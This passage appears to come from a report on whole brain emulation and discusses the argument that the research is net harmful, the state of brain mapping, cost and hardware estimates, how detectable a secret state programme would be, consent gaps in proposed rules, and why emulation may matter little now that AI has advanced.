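The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on LessWrong after the 2025 report on the field, develops the worry of the 2011 workshop into a general argument. Its author accepts that a complete emulation would be valuable, since it would have human values. But a project has to emulate the brain one aspect at a time, and some aspects, such as the slow molecular changes involved in learning, are much harder than others. Long before the project has a working emulation of a person, it will have models of neurons, small circuits and perhaps learning rules. AI developers, whose job is to find uses for such models, could use them immediately. On this view, the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and it is much more likely to stop before then.

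The author argues that using machine learning to fill in whatever researchers cannot copy would make things worse, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to be human. The software would become more capable while losing the human character that was supposed to make it safe. A secret project might avoid helping AI developers, but the author doubts that one large enough to succeed could prevent leaks.

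The argument is strongest about projects that aim at a complete emulation, and weaker about how much AI developers would gain. The author admits that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience has not advanced far enough. Another explanation is that AI developers have not needed neuroscience. The more they achieve without it, the less a partly emulated brain can add. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make AI arrive about a day sooner.

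In the comments on the essay, a researcher who agreed with its main point defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that small laboratory studies already reveal as much about it as a whole-brain map would. But human drives such as compassion, in the commenter's view, depend on a few thousand irregular groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which to study first, and the results might help people give AI good motives.

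The two also disagreed about treaties. The essay's author thought that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could together delay dangerous AI significantly, but not permanently. The commenter considered this extraordinarily unlikely because it would require restricting basic research worldwide. The commenter noted that research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and that when the United States tried to control the export of an algorithm, the controls failed and did not survive in court. Both were discussing AI research in general. Emulation also needs a great deal of equipment, which governments can control more easily than ideas.

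### What is still missing

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 5,000 people work on emulation, even counting the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They concluded that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

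In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons, based on a map of their wiring, that walks and grooms itself in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing the connections between neurons.

Progress in mapping has been faster. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. He thinks that, after advances in microscopy and automatic tracing, it could take about five years and cost $100 million. If both estimates are right, the cost has fallen at least seventyfold in about three years, and a government that last looked at the subject in 2023 would badly overestimate how difficult it is.

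Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, still expects human emulation to take decades. His optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he thinks the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but AI has developed so quickly that he is now less certain it would help.

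The 2025 report is technical, so it leaves ethical and social questions aside. But its project ideas include a DARPA-style programme for $100 million or more. For over $10 billion, about a decade from now or later, it suggests a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory. It proposes the coalition as a way to pay for human emulation, but the coalition might also prevent a race, since merging rival teams was one of the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013.

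### Whether a state could hide a programme

The 2026 memo contains the most detailed public estimates of what a human emulation would need. They are one author's rough calculations, made with a lot of help from Anthropic's Claude, and some of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The memo's author thinks the cheapest way to scan a human brain would be to swell the tissue with a gel and photograph it with optical microscopes. With faster microscopes than anyone has yet used for this purpose, it would take about 16,000 microscope-years, at a total cost of perhaps $4 billion. The number of microscopes depends on how much of a hurry the project is in:

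microscopes needed = 16,000 ÷ years allowed for the scan.

A one-year scan would take 16,000 microscopes, and between 1,000 and 2,000 people to process the tissue. Factories now make a few hundred research microscopes of roughly this kind each year, so the order would equal several decades of world output and be very hard to hide. A government willing to take ten years would need only 1,600 microscopes, which it might be able to spread over several ordinary-looking institutes. Racing would therefore make a programme easier for inspectors to detect. However, if McIntyre is right that a scan could cost less than $100 million, even a fast programme might look like a medium-sized biology laboratory.

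The raw images would take up about 10^21 bytes, or a billion terabytes. Even compressed a hundredfold, they would take up ten million terabytes until the project had extracted the wiring. The finished description of the brain would be tiny by comparison, so inspectors would have the best chance of noticing the project between the start of the scan and the deletion of the images.

Running the emulation would be less conspicuous. The memo estimates that one emulation needs the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. The lower figure in the 2008 roadmap implies only about a thousand. The memo's estimate is higher mainly because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 20,000 chips would draw 28 megawatts. That is enough for a small town, but a large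 AI data centre uses many times more.

Present hardware could not, however, run Shulman's armies and bureaucracies of billions of copies. Using a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, the memo calculates that all of them together could run about 2,000 emulations. A government with a twentieth of the world's chips could run 100 if it stopped using them for anything else, and a secret programme could have only a few.

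This limit will weaken with time. Memory determines how many chips are needed, so chips with four times as much memory would cut the number from 20,000 to 5,000. AI developers also know how to train a small model to imitate a large one, and someone might compress an emulation in a similar way. According to the memo, though, the result probably would not still behave like the same person over months or years.

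The estimates also show how sudden the arrival of emulation would be today. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the hardware for one emulation would cost $500 million, which gives an overshoot of 0.002. If somebody solved the remaining neuroscience tomorrow, the world would get a handful of very expensive emulations. If computing prices halve every two years, the overshoot will be about 2 in 2046 and 2,000 in 2066.

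### Programmes and rules in December 2026

No government is publicly known to be trying to emulate a human brain or to have a rule aimed at emulation. The project closest in name is privately funded. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, with money from a venture capitalist and other donors. The imaging measures blood flow and magnetic fields and cannot show individual synapses, so the result will not be an emulation.

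The largest simulation of a human-sized brain comes from China. In 2024, as Schons describes, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and five minutes of activity took about ten hours to compute. It was academic research, and nobody seems to have treated it as part of a race.

Recent policy proposals concern technologies related to emulation. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, advice to the European Commission from September 2026, covers systems that use AI to read or influence the brain activity of living people. In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah announced a bill for the same month that would ban "digital twins" of people without their explicit consent. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah was concerned with technology companies that build profiles from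 people's data, but her provisional definition includes any electronic representation that simulates a person's cognitive performance and has a personality. An emulation would meet that definition.

But the bill might not protect the people who most need it. It allows exemptions for research and for people who have died. Since every practical method of scanning a whole brain destroys it, the person would be dead by the time the emulation ran, and a laboratory might argue that it no longer needed her consent. Bills like this seldom become law, but anyone drafting a rule on emulation would have to close this gap.

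Treaty drafters would also have to decide what counts as an emulation. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute points out that scientists do not agree on what is "good enough". Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal definition does not require an emulation to learn, but Schons's list does. If a treaty covered only emulations that can learn, a state could legally build everything except the learning rules and add them quickly later. Without that requirement, the treaty might cover a harmless model of a fly.

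### Emulation after AI

Hanson's economic case assumed that nobody could write software as capable as a person, which now looks wrong. The memo's author thinks emulations will never compete with AI designed for the job. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run and worked at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled human. Cheaper chips will lower that cost, but they will also make AI cheaper. A state looking for scientists, soldiers or treaty inspectors would get far more of them by using AI.

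The speed limit is an even bigger problem for Salamon's plan than the cost. A brain model has to update its neurons about every tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must exchange signals before the next update. The memo therefore puts the likely maximum at about five times human speed. At that rate, a four-year lead gives the leader 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. A better network would help, but at a hundred times human speed each update would have to finish in a millionth of a second, about as long as a signal takes to travel between chips and back.

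Emulations might still be useful if somebody needs a particular person, or human judgement that comes from a human brain. The memo describes one case in which this could matter for safety, where the world stops developing more powerful AI and uses the pause to create emulations of people it trusts. It puts the chance that the world would agree to such a pause and that emulations would be useful in this way at 1 per cent. Salamon and Shulman had hoped that emulation would give one careful project enough time without anyone else's agreement. In the memo's scenario, emulation becomes useful only after states agree to control AI, so it could not substitute for that agreement.

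AI might also bring emulation closer. The memo estimates that with AGI doing the intellectual work, researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to test an emulated mouse and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. Most of that time would be spent waiting for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak through tissue, so even a much cleverer AI could not shorten it greatly. Two states with AGI would face the same delays, so the one that ordered its microscopes earlier might finish first.

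Skipping the mouse stage would save a hurried government up to four months on a project lasting 7 to 20 months. But small errors in how the emulated neurons change could alter a person's moods, learning and character as strongly as long-term drug use, and a faulty upload might, according to the memo, be "effectively drunk or insane". Such an upload would endanger other people if it were a copy of a leader or general and the government trusted it with power.
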